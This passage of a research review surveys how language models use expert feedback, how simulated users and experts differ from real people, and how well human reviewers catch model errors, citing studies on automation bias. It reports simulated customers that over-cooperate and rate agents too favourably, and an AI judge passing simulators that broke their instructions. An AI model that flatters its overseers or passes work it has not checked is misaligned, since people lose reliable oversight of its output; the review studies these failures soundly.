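Making the outputs more random in each round hardly helped. Generating 25 answers and discarding those already rejected helped more, but accuracy still fell short of the target. With this second remedy, a program also does part of the model's job by applying the verdicts.

### The same problem in newer models

The closest replication on 2026 models suggests that the strongest have largely overcome the problem, at least on simple tasks. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to write texts that met exact requirements, such as a given number of words or certain words in certain places. A program correctly reported every remaining violation, including how many words to add or delete if the length was wrong, and the model could revise up to eight times.

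GPT-5.6 Sol met all the requirements in 99.8 percent of cases, averaged over three kinds of requirement, and Claude Opus 5 did so in 99.0 percent. GLM-5.2 scored 75.7 percent, about the same as the much older and smaller Llama 3.1 8B (75.8 percent), and Qwen3.7 Plus scored 69.0 percent. The lowest score was 17.4 percent, for a very small Qwen model.

When Llama 3.1 8B and GLM-4 9B both revised drafts that GLM had written, Llama succeeded in 85.4 percent of cases and GLM in 8.3 percent, so better first drafts don't explain the differences between models. Models also differed in how they usually responded to the same request. For requests ranging from deleting 10 words to adding 20, one Qwen model typically left the length unchanged. Another deleted too many words when shortening a text and added too few when lengthening one.

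*Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared independent attempts with attempts that followed feedback, using 16 models and seven benchmarks. Some models resubmitted a rejected attempt unchanged. Others addressed all the feedback but broke requirements they had met before.

Feedback widened the differences between models on some tests and narrowed them on others. On HumanEval Pro, a programming benchmark, the best and worst of four models were 10.8 points apart with five independent tries, and 51.7 points apart when each new try followed a report on the failed tests. On a test of complex instructions, the gap shrank from 33.3 to 6.7 points. These comparisons used only 40 and 30 tasks, but the differences are large enough to affect the choice of model. In a simulated selection on HumanEval Pro with ten trial tasks, choosing the model with the best score over five independent tries gave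 an average guided accuracy of 70.8 percent on new tasks, while choosing by the score over three guided tries gave 96.8 percent.

### Editing the answer instead of replying

Models may fail partly because of how the feedback arrives. In an ordinary chat, the wrong answer stays in the conversation, and the model has to work out from a later message what to change and what to keep. *In-Place Feedback* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2025) had the expert edit the mistake directly in the model's answer and delete text that depended on it. The model then continued from the corrected text.

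They measured uptake of feedback on logic grids, puzzles in which clues determine facts such as who lives in each house and what they drink. Every cell of the grid has one right value, so a program can compare successive versions of an answer cell by cell. The correctness-preserving ratio is the share of correct cells that stay correct in the next version. The feedback acceptance ratio is the share of flagged cells that the next version gets right. The correction-through-reasoning ratio is the share of wrong cells that the feedback didn't mention but the next version gets right.

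Suppose 12 of a grid's 20 cells are correct, and the expert corrects four of the eight wrong ones. The next version keeps 11 of the 12 correct cells (92 percent), applies three of the four corrections (75 percent) and repairs one of the other four errors (25 percent). The grid now has 15 correct cells, but it still counts as a failure because every cell has to be right.

In the main test, a solver program acted as the expert and supplied the correct values for up to four wrong cells in each of nine rounds. That allows up to 36 corrections, enough to cover every cell in the largest grids. A model that copied every correction and left the other cells unchanged would have solved every puzzle without any reasoning. The table shows the share of puzzles solved by the end.

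| Model | Expert replies in a new turn | Expert's correction edited into the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.0% | 92.2% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 77.1% | 90.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.2% | 79.0% |

With ordinary replies, the models preserved more than 90 percent of correct cells from one version to the next, but losing one correct cell is enough to fail a puzzle. The models also applied fewer of the corrections as the conversation grew longer, and eventually repaired fewer than 10 percent of the errors that the feedback didn't mention. With edits, they applied more of the corrections in later rounds and repaired more of the unmentioned errors throughout.

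Choi and colleagues also tested oracle feedback, which supplies the right value for every wrong cell at once. A model that copied these values would finish after one round. In practice, accuracy rose much faster with edits than with replies. With edits, the models also preserved more correct cells and applied more corrections, except that Qwen preserved fewer correct cells in the first round.

GPT-5-mini, which is stronger than the models under test, made the edits, so they may have given those models extra help. In a control experiment, the models received the edited answer as an ordinary message. On science questions, this raised Qwen's final accuracy from 46.0 to 61.1 percent, while continuing directly from the edited text raised it to 69.0 percent. About two thirds of the improvement therefore came from having a stronger model locate and rewrite the mistake. On mathematics problems, sending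 the edited answer as a message didn't help, but continuing from it raised accuracy from 86.2 to 92.8 percent. However, a check found only 40.6 percent of the edits to Gemma's mathematics answers appropriate, so a careful human editor might do better.

In a smaller study with feedback from real people, fifteen participants who had each written at least one scientific paper refined a model's summaries of papers they knew. They rated editing above replying on all five questions, with the largest difference in fatigue, and rated a combination of the two highest. The ratings describe the participants' experience, and the study didn't score the summaries against a reference.

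Shortening the conversation doesn't seem to be enough to get the benefit of editing. When Choi and colleagues gave Gemma only its latest answer and the three most recent comments, it solved 23.4 percent of the grids, far fewer than with the full conversation. Jiang, Liu and colleagues found that removing earlier dialogue changed how often models stopped repeating themselves but didn't reliably improve their final success. In both cases, the model still received its latest faulty draft.

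### Editing the reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an expert can also correct that text. In Sahnan, Dutta and colleagues' *Co-FactChecker* (2026), an expert comments in ordinary language on how a model has checked a news claim. A second model uses the comments to edit the reasoning by removing or rewriting steps or adding guidance. The first model then continues from the edited reasoning and gives a new verdict.

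In the main experiments, GPT-4o-mini simulated the expert with access to the published fact-check. The system had to choose among closely related labels such as "mostly true" and "mixture". On a measure combining precision and recall, with a maximum of 1, it scored 0.28 on one collection of claims, against 0.24 for ordinary dialogue and 0.17 for the model alone. On another collection, the scores were 0.32, 0.28 and 0.23. The advantage over dialogue could be due to chance, since both 95 percent confidence intervals include zero. It also tended to shrink with larger models, falling on the second collection from 8 points with a 14-billion-parameter model to 2 points with a 70-billion-parameter one.

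Sahnan and colleagues also prove that editing can reach a lower error than dialogue, however informative the dialogue is. They assume that a wrong step keeps doing some harm as long as it remains in the text. Only editing can remove the step, so the conclusion follows almost immediately. The assumption would have to be tested for any particular model, and editing's smaller advantage with larger models suggests that the harm may be slight for them.

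Two professional fact-checkers and three researchers also tried both methods on 14 claims and preferred editing overall. In one case, however, the editing model misunderstood a participant's correct comment and changed the reasoning wrongly before the model under test received it. The participant had difficulty correcting the editing model.

In Deep Interaction, the user edits the reasoning directly, so no other model has to interpret a comment. Software marks the changes, removes most of what follows them, and condenses the result into a new prompt. For the large experiments, Zhou and colleagues simulated the user with a program called QAgent, which had reference solutions. In a comparison on 200 hard problems, the model had solved 150 after four rounds with QAgent's help and 172 with students' help.

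The model alone solved 54.2 percent of 20,000 difficult science and mathematics problems. One round of dialogue raised this to 65.2 percent, while one round of editing instead raised it to 74.9 percent. Dialogue therefore repaired 24 percent of the initial failures and editing 45 percent.

Zhou and colleagues also report a correction rate, the share of attempts in which the model gets the targeted step right. With ordinary dialogue, GPT-4o's correction rate was 67 percent, but one round solved only about 40 percent of the problems it had initially failed. In many cases, the solution evidently contained further errors, or the model made new ones after fixing the targeted step. Zhou and colleagues also acknowledge the risk that a model following edits more closely will follow wrong ones too.

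### What a low guided score can mean

A model may score low with guidance because it uses the feedback poorly, because it is weak at the task, or because the feedback is delivered poorly. Experiments by Choi and colleagues show how much the last two causes can matter for a single model. Qwen2.5-7B solved 10.3 percent of the science questions at first, and the table shows its accuracy after nine rounds of feedback.

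| Delivery | Feedback explains how to fix the error | Feedback only identifies the error |
|---|---|---|
| Reply in a new turn | 46.0% | 15.9% |
| Edit to the model's answer | 69.0% | 23.0% |

Qwen did much better than 15.9 percent when the comments explained the remedy, so it often used feedback when it didn't have to find the solution itself. A tester who saw only the 15.9 percent might conclude that it ignores feedback. Editing the answer raised accuracy further. Even the complete table can't show how many of the remaining failures came from ignoring a comment and how many from trying and failing to follow it. Separating the two would require comparing successive versions step by step, as the logic-grid measures do.

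Llama-3.1-8B gained nothing from the simulated person in the programming and research tasks of HAS-Bench, probably more because the tasks were difficult, or because it had to ask for help, than because it is generally unable to use correct feedback. In the experiments by Choi and colleagues, nine rounds of ordinary replies raised its accuracy on hard mathematics problems from 14.8 to 75.6 percent, though some of that gain may have come from the extra tries. With exact reports on length, it succeeded in 79.4 percent of cases, compared with 43.0 percent for the much newer Qwen3.7 Plus.

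## Do simulated experts behave like real people?

A model's guided score can depend heavily on what the simulated expert says and how, and real experts may comment differently. Researchers can measure how much this matters by replacing the simulated person with a real one while keeping the model and the tasks the same. Several groups have done this, but most replaced simulated customers or patients, who make requests and answer questions. There is much less evidence about experts who check a model's work.

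### When people replace a model verifier

Of the studies that replaced a simulated expert with real people, *GRACE* (Yi, Minot and Lee, 2026) comes closest to a proxy evaluation. Its system breaks a language model's answers about a research paper into single claims and sends the doubtful ones to a verifier. Confirmed claims join a store of trusted statements, which a model then uses to answer questions about the paper. In the main experiments, the verifier was GPT-4.1, which could read the whole paper. For 15 of the papers, *GRACE* also ran one round with 15 graduate students who knew the field, natural language processing.

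The model answered nine of 48 questions correctly (18.75 percent) whether the students or GPT-4.1 verified its work, up from eight (16.67 percent) before the verification round. Because the gain was only one correct answer, the test could hardly have shown a difference between the two verifiers.

On the same 29 claims, GPT-4.1 confirmed 10, rejected 6 and abstained on 13 (44.8 percent), while the students confirmed 11, rejected 17 and abstained on one (3.4 percent). These totals suggest that the students rejected most of the claims on which GPT-4.1 abstained, though Yi and colleagues don't report the decisions claim by claim. At least five students judged each claim, and if their judgements were pooled, a single reviewer might abstain more often than the group did.

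The study had no answer key, so it can show how the decisions differed but not which were correct. The students may have recognised errors that GPT-4.1 was unsure about, or they may have been more willing to guess. Either way, the difference would matter in a guided evaluation, because a rejection prompts the model under test to try again, while an abstention leaves the claim unresolved. The model would therefore get fewer objections from GPT-4.1 than from the students.

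A simulated expert can be less helpful than a person, even when it has the correct answers. In the Deep Interaction experiments, a model solved more problems with help from students than with help from a program that had the reference solutions.

### Verdicts and corrections from programmers

A stand-in can also be unrealistically reliable. *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) presents TiCoder, which helps a programmer choose among several programs written by a model. TiCoder shows the programmer a test, which is an input and the output the program should produce. The programmer either says whether the test is right or supplies the correct output, and TiCoder discards the programs that are inconsistent with the answer.

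In a large experiment, the reference solution answered in the programmer's place. In a user study, 15 programmers gave the answers themselves.

| Feedback | Reference solution answers: top program is correct | Programmers answer: they judge the programs correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 40% |
| Verdict on each test | 71% | 84% |
| Correct output for each test | 78% | 64% |

The figures for the reference solution are averages over seven models and two benchmarks after five answers. They imply that supplying outputs raises accuracy by 33.5 percentage points, but the paper's abstract reports an average improvement of about 46.

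When the reference solution simulated the expert, supplying outputs worked better than giving verdicts for every model, but with real programmers verdicts did better, at 84 percent to 64. Fakhoury and colleagues don't report that difference as statistically significant, and the two columns measure different things, so this is only weak evidence that the order reverses.

One task called for a function that finds the smallest number missing from a sorted list, starting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, the right output is 0. Every programmer who saw a test with that output accepted it, but half of those who had to supply the output themselves wrote 3, which caused TiCoder to discard every correct program. The reference solution never makes this mistake, so Fakhoury and colleagues treat their simulated results as an upper bound on what real users would achieve.

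The verdicts may also look better than they should, because the test in this example was right. If the test had given 3 as the output, some programmers might have accepted that too, out of automation bias (the tendency to go along with what a machine proposes).

### Simulated customers make the task easier

A much larger comparison used τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles requests from airline and retail customers, who are normally played by a language model. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 tasks, with three conversations per task. They compared these people with 31 simulators on the same tasks, using GPT-5.2 as the agent throughout.

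The agent completed 63.6 percent of the tasks with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models, completing up to 77.8 percent. It did worse with four models trained to imitate users or human conversation than with people, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' poor instruction following, not to greater realism.

The simulators were more cooperative than people and wrote differently. The table shows how often certain features appeared in the customer's messages.

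| Feature of the message | GPT-4o as customer | People |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 1.0% | 29.0% |
| Polite expressions | 49.0% | 15.3% |
| Expressions of uncertainty | 14.6% | 7.3% |
| Change of approach | 19.1% | 8.4% |

In one task, a customer wants to return an air purifier. When asked for a name, a postcode and, if possible, the order number, the person playing the customer typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273" and took eight turns to finish. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, gave the same details in full sentences, said it didn't remember the order number, and finished in three turns.

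Simulators also pushed back less than people did and were less likely to use accusatory language. When an agent found the wrong airline booking, the human customer answered "Wrong reservation" twice. GPT-4o, playing the customer, apologised for not knowing which booking was right and asked the agent to add three bags to the one it had found. Zhou and colleagues measured these reactions by matching words across whole conversations, so the figures don't show how often a customer objected to a particular mistake.

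If simulated experts are as reluctant to object as simulated customers, they will accept more wrong work than real experts would. This is only a guess, because a customer wants a refund or a flight, while an expert's task is to look for errors.

The simulators often rated the service more favourably too. GPT-5.1 rated the agent higher than people did, by 55 percent of the scale for human-likeness and 18 percent overall, but was slightly stricter about whether the agent had completed the task. In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025) had 40 people shop with Amazon's assistant Rufus, then gave the same tasks to models imitating each of them. These models, however, tended to rate their satisfaction more conservatively than the shoppers did.

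A more capable model doesn't reliably solve the problem. Zhou and colleagues combined measures of behaviour, task success and ratings into a 0–100 score of how closely a simulator resembles people. Comparing one group of human participants with another gives a score of 92.7, and the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, while the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7. More capable models tended to resemble people more closely only in the GPT family.

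Better instructions didn't solve this problem either. On 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, and show frustration after errors. The share of polite messages fell from 44 to 28 percent, closer to the 11 percent for people. But the model expressed uncertainty about twice as often as people did, and its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

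### Errors in both directions

The results so far suggest that simulators make an agent look too good, though Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that the error can go either way. To measure the difficulty of retail tasks from τ-bench, they ran each task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer. They then chose 18 tasks, three at each of the six possible success rates from 0 to 100 percent. Participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria played the customer in four tasks each, with GPT-4o still as the agent.

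The agent's average success rate on these 18 tasks was 50 percent with simulated customers, by design, and 45.2 percent with American participants. These averages are close partly because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. At a given level of difficulty, the average gap was 15.1 points. On tasks that the agent always failed with the simulator, it succeeded 30.8 percent of the time with people. On tasks with a simulated success rate of 60 percent, it succeeded only 39.0 percent of the time with people.

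Some of the gap on the hardest tasks is probably due to chance. An agent that completes a task 20 percent of the time will fail all five runs about one time in three. The tasks selected because the agent failed all five runs therefore include some that it can sometimes complete, and even a second set of simulated runs would probably have scored above zero.

The drop from 60 to 39 percent is harder to explain this way. The agent's success rate with the same simulator was 67.8 percent across all 115 retail tasks, so chance is more likely to have made the tasks at the 60 percent level look too hard than too easy. But only three tasks were at that level, so one unusual task could account for much of the difference.

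The size of the error also depended on who the real customers were. The table compares participants aged 18 to 34. The last column is the gap between success rates with simulated and real customers, averaged over the six difficulty levels.

| Participants | Success rate with people | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Standard American English | 49.2% | 13.0 points |
| United States, African American Vernacular English | 41.0% | 18.9 points |
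| India | 46.2% | 18.9 points |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 points |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 points |

The differences between countries were not statistically significant, but the difference between speakers of Standard American English and speakers of African American Vernacular English was. It was largest among participants aged 55 and over, where the agent succeeded 52.1 percent of the time with the first group and 33.4 percent with the second. Testing with a single simulated customer can't show that an agent serves one group worse than another.

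Seshadri and colleagues gave the simulator a nationality by assigning it a typical name and a home city. This shrank the average gap by 7.9 points for India, widened it by 8.6 points for Kenya, and hardly changed it for Nigeria.

Simulated and real conversations also failed for different reasons. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations of each kind. The agent alone was at fault in 48.9 percent of the simulated conversations and 24.5 percent of the real ones. The customer alone was at fault in 40.0 percent of the simulated conversations and 62.2 percent of the real ones, often because a real customer had misunderstood the task or followed only part of it. A developer who studied only the simulated failures would see more of the agent's own mistakes and less of how it copes with a confused customer.

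### Patients who leave things out

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, found a much larger difference. They gave 1,298 people in the United Kingdom descriptions of medical situations, such as a sudden severe headache. Participants chose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named conditions that might explain the symptoms. Some consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

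Given the full description, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3 percent. People who consulted the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2 percent. They were no better than the control group at choosing a course of action, and worse at naming a relevant condition.

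Bean and colleagues then had a language model play the patient in 300 conversations. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7 percent of cases and chose the right course of action in 57.3 percent.

The simulation would probably have been misleading about whether the chatbots help. The reported odds imply that the control group named a relevant condition in less than half of the cases, compared with 60.7 percent in the simulation. A tester comparing these figures would conclude that the chatbots helped, but the people who used them did worse than the control group. A fairer simulation would have included a control in which the simulated patient answered without a chatbot, because a language model playing a patient has medical knowledge of its own and might do quite well alone.

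Real patients lost information both when describing their case to the chatbot and when giving their final answer. Bean and colleagues closely examined 30 conversations. In 16 of them, the person's first message left out relevant details, and the person mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those 16. The chatbots still named a relevant condition in 66 to 73 percent of all conversations, depending on the model, but people left about half of these correct suggestions out of their final answers.

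The simulation also did not predict which situations people would find difficult. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and situation, the simulated patients chose the right course of action either every time or never, while real people's results varied much more. A 10-point increase in the simulated score corresponded to an increase of only two to three points in the human score. For naming conditions, the two scores were unrelated.

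All three chatbots date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. That would help when people leave out information, but they might still overlook a correct suggestion.

### Keeping to the script

A simulator can resemble a person and still fail to do what the tester asked. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) tested seven simulated customers on 375 tasks in telecommunications, air travel, retail and banking, always with GPT-5.5 as the agent. Each simulator had private instructions describing the customer's knowledge, goals and behavior. Claude Opus 4.8 used these instructions to write four to eight criteria for each task, then judged whether the simulator had met them.

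When only the simulator changed, the agent's success rate ranged from 64.4 to 79.6 percent. The gain from guidance in HAS-Bench also depended on which model played the simulated human. The simulators met all their criteria in 60 to 86 percent of conversations. In 24.4 percent of the cases where the agent succeeded, the simulator had broken at least one instruction.

The most common violation was giving information before the agent had asked for it. One simulated customer opened the conversation with a name and telephone number, although its instructions told it to wait. Volunteering information lowered the agent's success rate by only about four points on average, and sometimes the rate rose. In successful conversations, the agent made about one fewer tool call when the customer had volunteered information, so it got the same score for doing less of the work the task was designed to test.

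Violations that changed the customer's goal, such as giving up early or accepting a forbidden outcome, were rarer but reduced success by about 52 points. The tester would then blame the agent for a failure the simulator probably caused.

The judge, Claude, missed some violations. In the telecommunications tasks, the simulated customer also has to do things such as changing a phone's settings, and a program can check whether this happened. The program found 54 conversations in which the simulator had skipped a required action, and Claude had passed 23 of them on every criterion.

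No people took part in *UserProxyBench*, and Jain and Sandhu stress that a simulator that follows its instructions isn't necessarily realistic. The two goals sometimes coincide, as real customers also tend to wait until the agent asks for details. But they can conflict, because a simulator that always follows its script would never make some of the mistakes that people do. People caused most of the failures that Seshadri and colleagues examined, partly by not following all their instructions.

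### Which conclusions carry over to people

Absolute accuracy measured in a simulation doesn't hold with real people. Success with people was about five points lower than with simulated customers in the retail tasks, up to 14 points lower in the larger study of customer service, and more than 26 points lower for naming medical conditions. Testers can't correct for this by subtracting a fixed amount, because the gap varies, and on the hardest retail tasks success was higher with people.

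Even a test with real people doesn't give a single definitive figure, because the result depends on who judges success. In the customer-service experiments by Zhou and colleagues, a program judged each conversation by checking the final database. Of the conversations it marked as failures, the participants judged 70.6 percent successful.

Simulator errors may distort rankings of models less than their scores. If a simulator raises every agent's score by ten points, the ranking stays the same. But a simulator may help some agents more than others. Suppose agent A completes 80 percent of its tasks when the customer volunteers everything and 50 percent when it has to ask, while agent B completes 75 and 65 percent. With simulated customers who volunteer everything 90 percent of the time, A leads by 77 to 74 percent. With real customers who do so 30 percent of the time, B leads by 68 to 59 percent.

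The two studies of τ-bench can't show how often this happens, because people worked with only one agent in each. Zhou and colleagues therefore recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people work on a smaller set of tasks to check whether the ranking stays the same. They also cite *SimulatorArena* (2025), a study of 18 assistants for mathematics and writing, in which simulators given a profile of the user agreed better with human evaluations. This is encouraging for rankings, but the study simulated people who want help, not experts who check the work.

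Simulated people may match real ones on broad outcomes even when their individual choices differ. In the shopping study by Sun and colleagues, the models predicted well whether their human counterparts would buy something, scoring 0.9 out of 1 on a measure that combines precision and recall. But only about 2 percent of the model-human pairs chose the same product. A tester could therefore use such a simulator to estimate how many shoppers will buy something, but not which products they will choose.

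The simulator that most resembles people may not best predict how often an agent will succeed with them. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, GPT-5.1 scored 73.5 for overall resemblance to people and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 61.9. But across levels of difficulty, the agent's success rate with GPT-5.1 differed from its rate with people by an average of 17.2 points, compared with 8.6 points for Gemini. The difference between one group of people and another was about as large as Gemini's, at 8.1 points. In medicine, *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) compared patients played by language models with patients played by people, and found that the models reproduced the clinical content fairly well but differed in conversational style and emotional expression. For a simulated expert, the content of a correction probably matters more than its tone.

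It is uncertain how well these findings apply to experts. Unlike a simulated customer, which needs only a goal, a simulated expert also needs subject knowledge. In *MentalHospital* (2026), language models and clinicians interviewed the same virtual psychiatric patients. On five objective measures of clinical competence, the clinicians scored on average 37 points higher than the strongest medical model, although the best models were rated higher for diagnostic rigour. However, the clinicians conducted the interviews themselves rather than checking a model's work.

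These studies include only one direct comparison of simulated and real checkers, which used 15 graduate students and 29 claims and had no answer key. In the MarkovSim experiments, Lei and colleagues didn't have practising engineers review the same checkpoints as the proxy engineer. A real engineer might have approved more or less of the work, and might have caught the stress with the wrong sign that the proxy missed.

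## How well do real people verify model output?

A simulated expert is cheap and doesn't get tired, and it is never wrong if it has a correct answer key. When it rejects an output, the model has to try again. Human reviewers cost more, lose concentration, make mistakes, and sometimes lack the authority to block an output. How much these differences matter depends mainly on how many wrong outputs the reviewers let through. Researchers can measure this by giving professionals model outputs with known errors.

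### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to go along with what a machine proposes. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) divides the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, such as a doctor prescribing the wrong dose because a model recommended it, and errors of omission, such as a doctor overlooking a dangerous combination of drugs because the model didn't flag it.

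A common explanation is limited attention. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who attributed both automation bias and complacency to how people divide their attention. If they are right, expertise will help reviewers but won't make them immune to either, because experts have other demands on their attention too.

*Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that fits this explanation. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones.

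The radiologists saw only a suggested category. A language model also gives reasons, which can expose a mistake or make it more convincing.

### Wrong advice from a language model

In the trial reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

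Physicians who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received some with planted errors scored 73.3 percent. The first group's top diagnosis was right in 90.5 percent of cases and the second group's in 76.1 percent. These averages include three cases in which both groups received correct advice. If the two groups did equally well on those three, the second group was right in about 62 percent of the cases with a planted error. Only about 70 percent of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the effect on those who read the flawed advice was probably larger.

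However, the comparison group received correct advice, which may have helped physicians solve cases they would have got wrong alone, so not all of this difference is harm from the planted errors. Physicians given a planted error were misled and also lacked that help. A third group with no advice would have separated the two effects.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians in dermatology each answer 16 multiple-choice questions. After answering each question alone, the physicians saw the answer from CORA, a system that searches medical literature and cites its sources, and could then change their own. CORA's errors were genuine rather than planted.

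With CORA's advice, the physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 correct ones, so the advice helped on average. But in 48 of the 736 decisions, the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. The physician gave up the right answer in 17 of those 48 (35 percent). If a model is right 30 percent of the time, and a verifier accepts 95 percent of correct outputs and 35 percent of wrong ones, then by the earlier formula for imperfect verifiers, nearly half of the accepted outputs would be wrong.

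Physicians gave up their correct answer in 15 of 23 cases when they judged that at least one cited source supported CORA's wrong answer, and in only 2 of 25 when they judged that none did. The sources may have persuaded them, but a physician who already leaned towards CORA's answer may also have read the sources more generously. Chanda and colleagues didn't vary the citations experimentally, so they can't tell which came first.

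Much lower figures for automation bias often have a different denominator. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, with and without AI advice. They abandoned a correct judgement to follow wrong advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7 percent. The 560 include every assessment in which the advice was right or the expert was wrong to begin with. The same calculation for the dermatology study would give 17 out of 736, or 2.3 percent. The false acceptance rate is the useful figure for comparison with a stand-in expert.

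### Checking compared with simply agreeing

Chanda and colleagues' counts also show how well the physicians verified CORA's answers. CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions. In these, the physicians' accuracy fell from 52 percent before they saw its answer to 34 percent afterwards. In the other 644, their accuracy rose from 73 to 90 percent.

CORA was right 87.5 percent of the time, more often than the physicians who had its help. The physicians avoided 31 of CORA's 92 errors, but they gave a wrong final answer in 67 of the decisions that CORA got right. They would have scored about five percentage points higher by copying its answer every time.

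*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with an AI system did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. The losses occurred in tasks that required a decision, and combinations did better in tasks that involved creating something. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI system, but people tended to make the system's results worse when the system was better.

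Most of those experiments predate current language models, but later trials with physicians had similar results. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 physicians. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76 percent for physicians with access to a language model and 74 percent for those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes two further trials, including one from 2026, in which a model's help did raise physicians' scores. However, physicians using the model did not clearly outperform the model alone in either trial.

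A perfect verifier in a proxy evaluation can't reproduce this pattern, because it never rejects a correct output, as a real reviewer may. As the model improves, a real reviewer has more correct outputs to reject by mistake and fewer errors to catch.

### Where in a task people help

When a model carries out a task in several steps, a person can also help at one step and do damage at another. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and six everyday tasks, such as booking flights and paying by credit card. An agent wrote a plan, then carried it out in a simulated environment. Some participants could edit the plan, some could correct the agent's actions as it worked, some could do both, and some neither. The table shows how often the task ended with the correct result.

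| Task | No involvement | Plan only | Execution only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1: one step of the plan contains two actions | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Task 4: good plan | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Task 6: good plan, but the agent tends to choose the wrong itinerary | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| Average of all six tasks | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

Involvement helped when it came at the stage where the error occurred. In Task 1, one step combined two actions and the agent carried out only one of them, so it missed a transaction. Only people who could edit the plan had a chance to prevent this. In Task 6, the plan was fine, and only people who supervised the execution could correct the agent's choice of itinerary.

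The agent's itinerary didn't match the task description. Participants could have checked this, but most missed the error, and 77 percent of those who supervised only the execution ended with the wrong result. A simulated expert with an answer key would have caught the mistake every time.

Editing made the plan worse when it was already good. In Task 4, the success rate fell from 95 to 75 percent among people who could edit the plan but not supervise its execution. Participants deleted steps 394 times and added steps 183 times, though the counts don't show how many of those changes did harm. In the study by He and colleagues, involvement also didn't make people's trust better match the quality of the agent's work. Many participants trusted the flawed plans, whether or not they could edit them.

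People who could edit the plan also reported more mental demand, time pressure and frustration. The participants were crowdworkers who earned a £0.05 bonus for each good plan and each correct result, so experts with more at stake might check more carefully. But the tasks required no special knowledge, and the errors were much simpler than those an engineer or physician would have to find.

### Review in everyday work

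Companies that use agents depend heavily on human checking. *Measuring Agents in Production* surveyed 86 systems in production or pilot use. Of these, 74 percent relied mainly on human evaluation, and in 68 percent the agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes. In interviews, teams also said that experts make the final check on their agents' output. These figures don't measure how many errors the reviewers catch.

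In three experiments reported in *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), a person working with a team of agents caught 12, 12 and 26 percent of the errors that one group of agents introduced. These figures don't show how often the person missed an error, because an agent may have caught it first, and because the analysis follows corrections and so leaves out errors that nobody noticed. The person rarely did the repair and also introduced errors, including a wrong data folder and a value that was off by a factor of ten, both of which another member of the team caught.

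Some errors get past several qualified people. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes a court filing that cited nonexistent cases. The lawyer who filed it didn't notice, and neither did the trial court, which relied on those cases in an order that an appeal court later set aside. Fabricated references have also passed peer review at leading conferences. In both examples, reviewers could have found the errors in minutes by looking up the references, which takes no unusual skill. These examples were selected, however, and nobody knows how many similar errors reviewers have caught.

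Errors may also be easy to miss because they are rare. *Flow-by-Flow* cites a study of clinical summaries written by language models that found hallucinations (invented content) in 1.47 percent of cases and omissions in 3.45 percent. In the physician trial, by contrast, half of the recommendations in the flawed group contained an error. Reviewers in everyday work have less reason to expect errors, so they may catch a smaller share of them than the trials suggest.

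Human review can also work well. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. Errors were common in these notes, and a misheard word often looks wrong on the page. Omissions are harder to find, because the reviewer has to notice that something is missing.

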